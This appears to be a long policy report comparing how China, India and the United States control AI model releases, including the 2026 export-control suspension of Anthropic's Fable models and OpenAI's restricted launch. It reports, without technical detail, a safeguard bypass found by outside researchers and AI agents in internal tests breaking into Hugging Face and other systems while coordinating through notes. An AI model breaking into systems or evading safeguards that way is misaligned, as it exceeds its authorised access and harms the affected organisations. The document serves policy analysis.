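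The list of 31 risks doesn't mention help with building weapons or breaking into computers, although officials could treat either as a danger to national security. The pass rates are also better suited to checking ordinary content than to checking for rare disasters. If a company's bank of 2,000 questions included the minimum of 50 about promoting terrorism, a model that answered all 50 badly and the rest well would score about 97.5%. If the refusal test included the minimum of 20 questions on that risk out of 500, and the model refused all but those 20, it would refuse about 96%, so it would usually pass both tests.

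An official with a test account would probably notice such a model. These official tests matter more because the company writes its own questions, but the CAC doesn't publish what its testers ask. CSET's translators were also unsure how far the authorities could enforce the standard's stricter parts on companies that compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

### The length of the queue

The number of approved services has grown quickly. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* gives the figures for 2024, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives those for 2025. The latest figures are in the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

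| End of | Services filed with the national office | Apps registered with local offices |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The older algorithm registry is separate and much longer. By April 2025 it held 3,739 generative tools from about 2,353 companies, according to Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry*. A large count of "registered" Chinese AI may therefore include many tools that went through only the easier procedure.

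The national office's monthly average was about 20 completed filings in 2024, 37 in 2025 and 50 in the first ten months of 2026. These figures are not enough to calculate the typical wait, because the office doesn't publish when companies applied, how many are waiting or how many gave up. At the September and October rate of about 66 a month, a backlog of 400 applications would take about six months to clear, and one of 100 would take about six weeks.

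A count of formal refusals would not help much either. A lawyer told Bit Wise that it isn't really possible to fail, because a company that doesn't pass changes its model and tries again. Some companies may repeat this for a long time. The FDA's figures include withdrawn and deleted applications, but the CAC announces only the services that pass.

Another of the lawyers said that in 2024 the CAC was struggling to keep up and was considering reserving the full review for riskier models. That spring it had relaxed its security assessments for data exports, partly because it couldn't process them all. For AI, it has responded in part by sending simpler cases to local offices. Apps that directly call a model already filed need only local registration. In September and October 2026, 224 of these apps registered, compared with 133 full filings at the national office.

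### Small developers and downloaded models

The lighter route gives small developers a reason to use somebody else's model. Developers need the full filing if they build a model, fine-tune one or run a copy themselves, according to *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*, a guide from AppInChina, a company that sells help with Chinese regulation. Suppose two students make homework helpers. The first pays for access to a large company's filed model and registers with her local office. The second downloads an open model and runs it on a rented server to save money, so he needs a full filing, with test questions, blocked keywords and a report on his training data.

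This makes some sense, because the company that supplies the first student can filter answers centrally, while the second student could remove the filters. But a full filing requires far more effort from him, relative to the size of his project, than from a large company, and his model may be no more dangerous than hers.

The measures regulate people who provide a generative AI service to the public and don't mention publishing weights. A developer can argue that publishing weights alone needs no filing, because a downloaded model produces no output until someone runs it, although the wording is ambiguous. Anyone who uses the weights to offer a public service in China has to file. Local researchers are therefore free to study downloaded models, but the review also won't stop someone from using one privately to cause harm.

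Phones are a harder case because a model can run on the phone itself, without sending questions to a company's server. Three of the services approved in September and October 2026 worked this way. The standard requires phone-based services to check answers against a keyword list and update it when the phone goes online. Officials can impose this duty on phone-makers more easily than on somebody who installs a model at home.

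### What happens to unfiled services

App stores began enforcing the rules before the 2023 measures took effect. On 31 July that year, one leading store announced the removal of nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services, according to the lawyers 解 and 赵 in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023). The store told developers that they lacked the necessary licences. In 2026 Huawei added a check for AI filings to its app store's review. Approved services must display the filed model's name and number so that a store or customer can check them.

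The Chinese government can block foreign services that break the rules. Local authorities have also penalised website operators in China for providing unauthorised access to ChatGPT, according to Digital Watch's *China cracks down on unauthorised ChatGPT access*. OpenAI restricts API access from mainland China, so some of these sites were evading the company's rules as well as the government's.

Officials also run campaigns against AI products that break the rules. In Shanghai in 2025, they took down about 2,700 AI agents for various violations in a campaign that targeted unregistered services among other things, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025). Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) reports that the first phase of a national campaign in 2026 dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products.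 That campaign targeted missing labels and weak content filters as well as failure to file. Still, 14,000 is more than six times the number of services and apps that had filed or registered by October, which suggests that many developers of small products don't follow the rules.

Penalties can be mild. Xinhua's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026), a list of enforcement cases, describes a company in Jiangsu that skipped the security assessment for two websites that passed users' questions to several large models. The local office warned the company and ordered it to correct the problem and discipline those responsible. A company in Sichuan had also failed to label AI-generated content in its mini-program, a small app that runs inside WeChat, and officials ordered the program offline.

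Losing access to customers probably matters more to most businesses than a warning. A public service has to be visible to attract users, so officials and app stores can find it too, and even a modest penalty can work when detection is that likely. Officials don't have to look for researchers who run models on their own computers, because the rule excludes them.

All this still rests on interim rules. China had no dedicated AI statute in January 2026, as the lawyers 贾 and 龙 note in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* (2026). The government promised in November to speed up AI legislation, but the CAC's notice later that month still cited the 2023 measures as its authority for filing.

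### India's advisory of 1 March 2024

On 1 March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent online platforms an advisory on AI. Platforms would need the "explicit permission of the Government of India" to make "under-testing / unreliable" AI models, software or algorithms available to people on the Indian internet, according to LatestLY's *Seek Nod Before Launching AI Models in India*. They would also have to label such models as fallible, and the ministry suggested warning users with a pop-up. Other provisions covered bias, threats to elections and the labelling of synthetic media.

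The advisory didn't specify how much testing was enough or how reliable a model had to be. Every large language model sometimes gives wrong answers, so a cautious company could have concluded that any such model needed permission, while another could have judged its own model reliable and gone ahead without it. China's phrase about public opinion is also vague, but a company there can ask an office that handles filings every day.

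The permission rule had a weak legal basis. The ministry relied on rules that require intermediaries, such as social networks, to take care over what people post. A chatbot writes its own answers, so its developer may not be an intermediary. IAPP's *India’s foray into regulating AI* points out that advisories are not binding rules under Indian law, although they indicate what the government wants.

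The advisory followed a December 2023 advisory on deepfakes, but a more immediate cause was the government's anger at how Google's Gemini chatbot answered a journalist who asked whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) connects the advisory to that episode and to the coming national elections.

Developers objected at once. Aravind Srinivas, who runs the AI search company Perplexity, called it a "bad move by India", and start-ups feared that it would hold back their work. Within days the minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said that only large platforms, not start-ups, would need permission. The advisory itself contained no such limit, so start-ups had to rely on the minister's posts on social media. Sinha (2024), in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, called the advisory a "rushed foray" into regulation.

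On 15 March the ministry issued a replacement that dropped the permission requirement but kept the labelling, according to IPRMENTLAW. Mondaq's *Navigating MeitY’s Advisory on Deployment of AI Models* instead reports that eight large platforms still needed approval. The first account is more convincing, partly because Nachiappan (2024) also writes in *India’s Nimble AI Approach* that the government withdrew the original advisory. Nachiappan took the reversal as a sign of agility, which seems generous, since the ministry could have consulted developers before announcing the requirement.

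No company is known to have applied for permission under the advisory, or to have been penalised by the ministry for not applying. Two weeks was a short time to prepare an application, and the ministry had not set up a review comparable to China's.

India has not revived the permission rule. In November 2025 the ministry published AI governance guidelines that rely mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures. In February 2026 it added a binding requirement to the rules for intermediaries that synthetic media be labelled. Platforms can meet this requirement without waiting for an official to approve a model.

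### Why China's rule lasted

The difference partly reflects what each regulator already had in place, since both governments had political motives. The Carnegie Endowment describes information control as a central goal of China's algorithm rules, and the Indian government acted after a chatbot gave an unwelcome answer about its leader. But China already had offices, blocked keywords and companies used to obeying instructions about content, so the CAC could add chatbots to work it was already doing. India's ministry would have had to build a review process from almost nothing.

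The Chinese authorities also chose an event they can observe without reading code, the opening of a chatbot to the public. India's advisory also concerned availability to users, but it required permission only for "unreliable" models, a term nobody had defined. The advisory might have lasted longer if the ministry had named the largest public services and told them what to submit.

India had some control over app distribution. In 2020 it blocked TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps, so it could probably have forced an AI app out of the stores. But blocking named apps is much easier than checking every new one. China can leave much of the checking to app stores because each approved service has a filing number that the stores can ask for.

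China may also find it easier to impose delays because many of the leading foreign chatbots are unavailable there. A company waiting for approval mainly risks losing users to Chinese rivals that also had to wait. Indian start-ups were competing with products that people in India already used, and the ministry did not tell them how long permission would take.

Even so, China's record is limited evidence about safety review, because nobody outside the CAC can tell how many dangerous answers registration prevented, or how much of the delay came from politics. Critics of American proposals, such as Loesel (2026) in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, cite China's record as a warning that officials can turn registration into control over what a model may say. This can happen wherever officials can hold back a launch without giving reasons or meeting a deadline, even if they ask only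 about safety at first.

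## The United States' control of frontier model releases in 2026

No American law requires a company to get approval before it releases an AI model. But in 2026 the federal government controlled when two companies could offer their most capable models, using export law for one and a request for the other.

Officials became worried in April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could quickly find and exploit decades-old flaws in widely used software. Anthropic let only a small group of organisations use it. The company was already in a legal dispute with the government. It had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and in February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its technology.

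### From drug-style approval to a voluntary order

On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the White House adviser who compared AI review to drug approval, said the administration was considering an order under which new models would be released only "after they've been proven safe". According to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026), this would probably mean more work for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit. CAISI had about 30 staff, had received $30 million since 2024 and had carried out 40 evaluations, or roughly 20 a year. That rate might be enough for new models from a few leading laboratories but not for every update.

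Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that some officials favoured giving the government first access to new models without the power to block them. The draft order that circulated two weeks later took this approach. According to PPC Land (2026), it let developers show a model to the government up to 90 days before giving it to selected partners, and ruled out any licensing requirement.

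Some companies still found 90 days too long and preferred about 14, KRDO reported. Others feared that the wait would stop them from sharing models with allied countries that run their own safety tests. Trump called off the signing on 21 May, hours before the ceremony, because the order "could have been a blocker", according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026).

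On 2 June the president signed Executive Order 14409 without a ceremony. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), shortens the 90 days to 30. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of models' cyber abilities to decide which are "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get it next. The 30 days precede release to those partners, so the public may wait longer.

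Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. This limits only what officials can do under that section. Section 5 preserves the powers other laws already give them, including export controls.

### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that a person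 close to Anthropic told Reuters the government had approved the release.

The government then learned that Amazon researchers had reported a way to bypass one of Fable's safeguards on security work. On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence before letting any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use either model. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg story, says the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. The licence requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees because sharing controlled technology with them counts as a deemed export.

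Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Spencer Fane, in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The shutdown took longer for some users. The programmer Simon Willison, who was sending Fable a greeting about once a minute, got his last reply just before 9:58 p.m., according to the log he published (Willison, 2026).

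Commerce loosened the controls in stages. On 26 June a second letter allowed Mythos 5 for organisations on an attached list, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick reserving the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June Commerce withdrew the controls altogether, and Fable returned the next day. These examples show how far the shutdown went beyond the letter:

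| User and model | Licence needed under the 12 June letter? | Access from 12 June | Access after 26 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| American in Ohio, Fable 5 | No | None | None until 1 July |
| French student in Ohio, Fable 5 | Yes | None | None until 1 July |
| American at a listed organisation, Mythos 5 | No | None | Restored |
| Foreign employee of the same organisation, Mythos 5 | Yes | None | Restored |

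Officials therefore released the version with fewer safeguards first. That makes sense if they cared mainly about who used the model, since they could check a list of organisations but not the hundreds of millions of people who might use Fable. The 2021 rule on hacking tools works similarly.

### Whether a chatbot's answer is an export

The letter relied on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence because an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave this concern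 about military intelligence users some factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for applying the provision to all foreigners, whatever their country or purpose.

A more basic difficulty is that people who use Fable never receive the model. They send questions to a server and get answers back, while the weights stay on the server. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export, provided no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

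Commerce could respond that a foreign laboratory can train its own model on another model's answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this would be enough. Export rules exclude object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably shouldn't make a chatbot's answers a controlled release.

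Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested another theory, that an individual answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. This avoids the question of whether the user received anything, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not mention individual answers.

Commerce had a stronger case for restricting foreign engineers at Anthropic who work directly with the weights than for restricting Fable's ordinary users, because the weights are the technology itself. Yet the 26 June letter exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos and left the claim over Fable's users in place.

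Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also questioned the procedure. In a letter of 18 June, they asked whether Commerce had followed the public notice and interagency process that the 2018 act requires before it identifies an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the department did not need one to issue this kind of letter.

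Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The department withdrew the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide whether it had the authority to impose them.

### Finding flaws to fix them or to exploit them

The dispute over Fable was partly about whether the model had done anything dangerous. With the technique in the Amazon report, Fable identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Defenders and attackers would both want this information, just as they both want penetration-testing tools.

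Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company tries to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each request and answer, and block those that look harmful. Searching for security flaws falls between clearly harmful work, such as building a chain of exploits, and clearly harmless work, such as ordinary programming, so Fable's classifiers block it even though many of the people asking are defenders. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable than for any earlier model, and says the Amazon technique reached only a borderline task of this kind.

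To support this, Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Three less capable ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it was right to test what Fable added to the tools attackers already had.

The government's side is harder to assess because the letter contained no technical details. Kessler said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and referred questions about the analysis to CAISI. Officials told Axios that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised its concerns. The officials may reasonably have feared that a minor flaw in the safeguards would lead to a larger one. Anthropic expects someone to find a "universal jailbreak" eventually, meaning a technique that unlocks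 a wide range of harmful abilities, although nobody had found one for Fable by 30 June.

Anthropic has proposed that the industry score such techniques on how much ability they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to turn into an attack, and how easy they are to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first two. A shared scale would have given Commerce and Anthropic specific criteria to discuss, though they could still have scored the same technique differently.

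To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which Fable then passes to an older model. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) similarly warns that its safeguards may interrupt legitimate work because attack and defence "can initially look similar". OpenAI also looks for patterns across a user's conversations, which gives it more evidence of purpose than a single request does, but a researcher with a new account has no such history.

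### What the shutdown did to researchers

There is little public record of how the 18 days affected research. Neither Commerce nor Anthropic has published a count of interrupted studies, and most accounts concern businesses and security teams. On 14 June, more than 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Axios reported, without giving figures, that the loss had weakened the cyber abilities of American allies.

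The letter required a licence for any foreigner, with no exception for people testing the safeguards, so it would have covered safety research too. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped to test Fable before its release, would have needed a licence to continue. Foreign members of Anthropic's safety staff would also have needed one, until 26 June for work on Mythos and until 30 June for work on Fable. American academics needed no licence but lost access anyway. Eighteen days is probably short enough that most researchers could wait or use another model, but nobody knew on 12 June how long the restrictions would last.

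The new classifier may affect them for longer. A researcher studying how AI models find software flaws will trigger it more often than someone writing a web page. A weaker model then answers instead, which doesn't help if the study is about Fable. Anthropic now invites outsiders to report ways around Fable's safeguards through HackerOne, a service that handles such reports for companies. This helps people who test safeguards, but not those who need the blocked abilities for defensive work.

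### OpenAI's limited release

On 25 June news broke that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that on 26 June the company offered the model to about 20 companies, each of which the government had approved. OpenAI had been showing officials the model for a month and had expected to stagger the release, but it had not expected officials to approve each customer.

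CAISI tested GPT-5.6 while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July. The government then dropped its restrictions, and OpenAI scheduled the general release for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. That is far shorter than the average of 144 days the FDA takes to process a 510(k) application. But OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and defenders.

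OpenAI described its restraint as voluntary, and no letter like Anthropic's is known to have forced it. But it had just seen what Commerce could do. At the July hearing, a congressman asked whether the government could make the next laboratory come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the route in the June order. The order forbids officials to read a licensing requirement into it, but a company that expects an export-control letter if it declines a review has much the same reason to wait as one that needs a licence. In China, too, officials treated a filing rule as an approval requirement before the written rules did.

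### Rules that only some companies have seen

The order gave officials until 1 August to write the details of the voluntary scheme. A White House official told Axios that they finished on time, but they have no plans to publish the result (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). On 4 August they went through it with invited companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia.

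Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on that meeting. According to Axios' *Scoop* (4 August 2026), the framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. During the 30 days, the models would stay in high-security environments, with detailed records of who used them and limits on employees' access.

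Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes the last point to mean that a company's own staff might not be able to use their model freely while the government examines it. This restriction would address a gap, since a company can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it. But unless the rules make an exception, it would also delay the work of the safety team, which has the most reason to study a finished model before its release.

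A compute threshold lets any developer estimate in advance whether a rule will apply to its model. Under the American framework, a start-up can't run the classified tests itself and would have to know whom to ask. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that people in the industry were still unsure which models counted, and that one of them summed up the official definition as "you know what I mean". They were also unsure how to approach the government and who would review their models.

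Many smaller companies seem likely to fall outside the framework because their models are less advanced, but they do not know when they will need a review. The established laboratories commented on a draft and know the officials involved, so they can plan a launch around the 30-day period. A newcomer might learn that its model is covered only after it has promised customers a release date, and its investors may not want to pay for the delay.

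A coalition of 28 groups, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress, asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. The groups argued that sharing it only with the largest companies could entrench those companies (Americans for Responsible Innovation et al., 2026). They accepted that the government might have to keep some parts secret. Publishing the exact tests could help developers prepare for them without making their models safer, and might give attackers ideas. But these risks don't justify hiding the deadlines, who makes the decision, or how a company can challenge it.

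### Models that nobody can recall

The framework leaves out open models and says that it does not restrict them once they are public. An American company that publishes weights therefore avoids the review, but customers may prefer a closed model that the government has examined. According to Nolan, open developers weren't sure in August whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

The exclusion also covers models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, the Chinese developers whose open releases worry US officials most. Reviewing those models would do little good anyway, because their developers do not need American permission. The members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick in June asked whether open models still available to anyone had the same abilities as Fable. Anthropic's tests suggest that at least one Moonshot model did on the tasks in the Amazon report.

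Lutnick's letter worked because Anthropic controlled access to its models and could turn them off in an evening. If it had published Fable's weights on 9 June, people around the world would have had copies by the 12th. A licence requirement could have stopped Anthropic from distributing more copies, but it could not have recalled the existing ones or stopped their owners from sharing them. Commerce might also have lost its authority over the published version, since export rules generally exempt software that is already widely available. In the 1990s the government withdrew that exemption for encryption code, but PGP still spread abroad.

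Export controls are therefore most useful before the first copy of a model's weights gets out. They can keep unpublished weights from foreign companies and perhaps delay an American developer's decision to publish. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled the export of some weights, but Trump's officials dropped it that May. Controlling weights directly would have a much stronger legal basis than treating every chatbot answer as an export. But it would burden open research more, because a foreign scientist who wants to examine a model's internal workings needs the weights, not just its answers.

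### The September accord

By September the main worry was what models did before release. During the summer OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in its internal security tests had broken into Hugging Face, the site for sharing models. The trouble had begun in May, when agents testing an unreleased model started leaving each other notes and eventually divided up the work. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' systems during tests. A government review just before release would have come too late to prevent any of this.

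On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed safety commitments at the White House. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, give the responsible staff enough authority to stop models from hacking, bring in outside evaluators, and have an independent board committee review their progress. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and announced no penalties for breaking it.

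The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with Trump's AI task force. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to hold their first board committee review by then.

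The accord doesn't require approval for a release, and it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies choose the auditors and presumably pay them, so it is important that somebody checks the auditors' work. But the accord does cover unreleased models, which an inspection at launch can't do. Companies can also meet its commitments without asking an official to decide which of their projects are safety research.

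### Whether Congress should create a power to block releases

Anthropic supported binding rules even on 12 June, the night it lost its two models. It wrote in a statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statutory process that was transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". On 30 June it proposed giving officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, sharing information about ways to bypass those safeguards, and providing computing power for joint research. It wanted the resulting rules to be written into law and to apply equally to its competitors. Such rules would cost a company of Anthropic's size little but might burden smaller rivals more, which is a reason for caution about the details.

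Representative Lori Trahan is a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight of frontier AI under civilian leadership. Nolan reports her argument that oversight should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus", where the June order largely puts it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, that would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment. The report also points out that a voluntary scheme has gaps if a major developer declines to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

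The best argument for a statute is that the government already blocks releases without one. It does so by private letter, under a contested reading of export law, and has published no standard for regaining permission. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July that officials were making major policy in letters to single companies. The unpublished August framework has drawn similar complaints, even from critics of regulation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research group, called it a "de facto licensing regime" made behind closed doors.

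Opponents worry first about delay, which also harms security if defenders can't use the best model to find flaws in their own systems. The order's route through trusted partners helps large defenders, such as banks, but not a volunteer who maintains a free program. A statute could set a firm deadline, but releasing a model automatically when it passes would be dangerous if the tests had found something serious. Making the agency ask a judge for more time would be safer. The agency would also need more people. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, wants CAISI to get $50 million to $100 million a year. By May, it had received $30 million in total.

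Critics also fear favouritism. When Trump signed the order, Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute warned that the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies such as Anthropic (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). Anthropic received Lutnick's letter ten days later. In July the Cato Institute (2026) argued that an AI version of the FDA would probably punish companies out of political favour.

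The events of June don't prove that officials treated Anthropic and OpenAI differently without good reason. Anthropic was the first to offer the public a model of this kind, and OpenAI soon faced restrictions too. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order, with threats of prosecution, three days after its launch. A well-drafted licensing law, with published criteria and a right of appeal, would make it easier to tell whether officials had a good reason to treat two similar companies differently. It would also protect a company from a hostile official better than export law does.

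Congress could also settle the question of authority, at least under export law. The First Amendment would remain an obstacle, and the White House said in June that overseeing all new models would have "chilling effects on free speech". A firm deadline for decisions and quick access to a judge would meet the main objections in Bernstein's case, but that case did not decide whether a model's weights or answers count as speech.

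Legislation doesn't look close. Duball reported in September that Trump still opposed it and that Congress was at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said an earlier House AI task force's proposals were obsolete because the technology had advanced.

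## Separating safety research from capabilities research

AI companies increasingly use their newest models to help build the next ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, proposes slowing this down by law. After training a frontier model significantly more capable than earlier ones, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it for capabilities research on future frontier models. During the wait, the company could still use the model for security and for alignment, which means getting models to behave as their developers intend. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

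Amodei worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models improve the next generation of models. He thinks models may soon be able to build their successors without human involvement, and that letting them do so would be dangerous. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company also delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment.

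The proposal depends on telling safety research from capabilities research, and Amodei admits that the boundary is sometimes unclear. He suggests that outside evaluators working inside the company could help draw it. Some projects show that these evaluators would have a better chance than someone who saw only the code.

### Projects that could go either way

Reinforcement learning from human feedback grew partly out of safety research. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used it to teach simulated robots goals that are hard to write down. People look at two results and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to score the preferred result higher, and developers then train the original model to earn high scores. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to language models. People preferred answers from their 1.3-billion-parameter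 model to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The method made the model both better behaved and much more useful to customers.

A reviewer who opened the code would find a short formula. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If two answers score 2 and 1, the formula gives a 73% probability that a person prefers the first. The formula is the same whether the people comparing answers are rewarding honesty or better programming. To tell which, a reviewer would have to read the instructions those people were given and a sample of their choices, and might find that they were rewarding both.

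Interpretability research, which studies a model's inner workings, can later help capabilities research. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of a language model that find an earlier copy of the current word and predict that whatever followed it will come next. After reading "Harry Potter" once, the model can use them to predict "Potter" the next time it sees "Harry". Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues then used tests based on this behaviour to design H3, an architecture meant to process long texts faster. A reviewer of the original experiments would have seen programs that ran models, recorded their internal activity and drew charts, with no sign of H3, which other people had not yet thought of.

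Developers can also use a safety test to make a model better at the dangerous task it measures. Suppose a test gives a model a practice network to break into and records 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Reinforcement learning uses this kind of score to train a model. A reviewer could tell the test from a training program, because the training program has extra code that adjusts the model's weights according to the score. But anyone with the test could add that code. Even without it, a developer could train 20 versions of a model, test them all and keep the one that is best at hacking.

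Developers also filter training data, both to make models safer and to make them more capable. Guilherme Penedo and colleagues at Hugging Face reported in 2024 that keeping only educational web pages raised a model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 33% to 37%. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about biological threats from a model's training data, which made it harder to teach the model about them later and did not noticeably harm its other abilities. In both cases a reviewer would see a classifier that scores each document and a rule for dropping some of them. To learn what the classifier detects, the reviewer would need the examples its developers trained it on. Better filtering can make the next model more capable, though Amodei counts writing code to filter data among the "mundane" uses of AI in AI development.

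### Measuring the effect instead

A regulator could ignore the code and measure whether a project makes models safer or just more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) examined how well existing safety tests separate the two. It combined dozens of models' results on knowledge and reasoning tests into one capability score per model. These scores captured about three-quarters of the variation in the results. It then calculated the correlation between the models' capability rankings and their rankings on each safety test, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

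Scores on ETHICS, a test of moral judgement, and TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat popular misconceptions, each had a correlation of about 0.8 with models' general capabilities. A company could probably raise both scores by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

How closely a model's calibration correlates with its capability depends on how calibration is measured. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The Brier score, a common measure, also improves when a model gives more correct answers, and its correlation with capability was about 0.95. Another measure includes only the gap between confidence and accuracy, and its correlation was about 0.2. Safety scores on a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons had a strong negative correlation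 with capability, because more capable models knew more.

Several of the same researchers tried to separate honesty from knowledge in a later test called MASK (2025). They asked a model a neutral question to find out what it believed, then pressured it to say something else. A model that had the facts wrong but stuck to its belief counted as honest. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest. This suggests that better tests can separate some kinds of safety from general ability.

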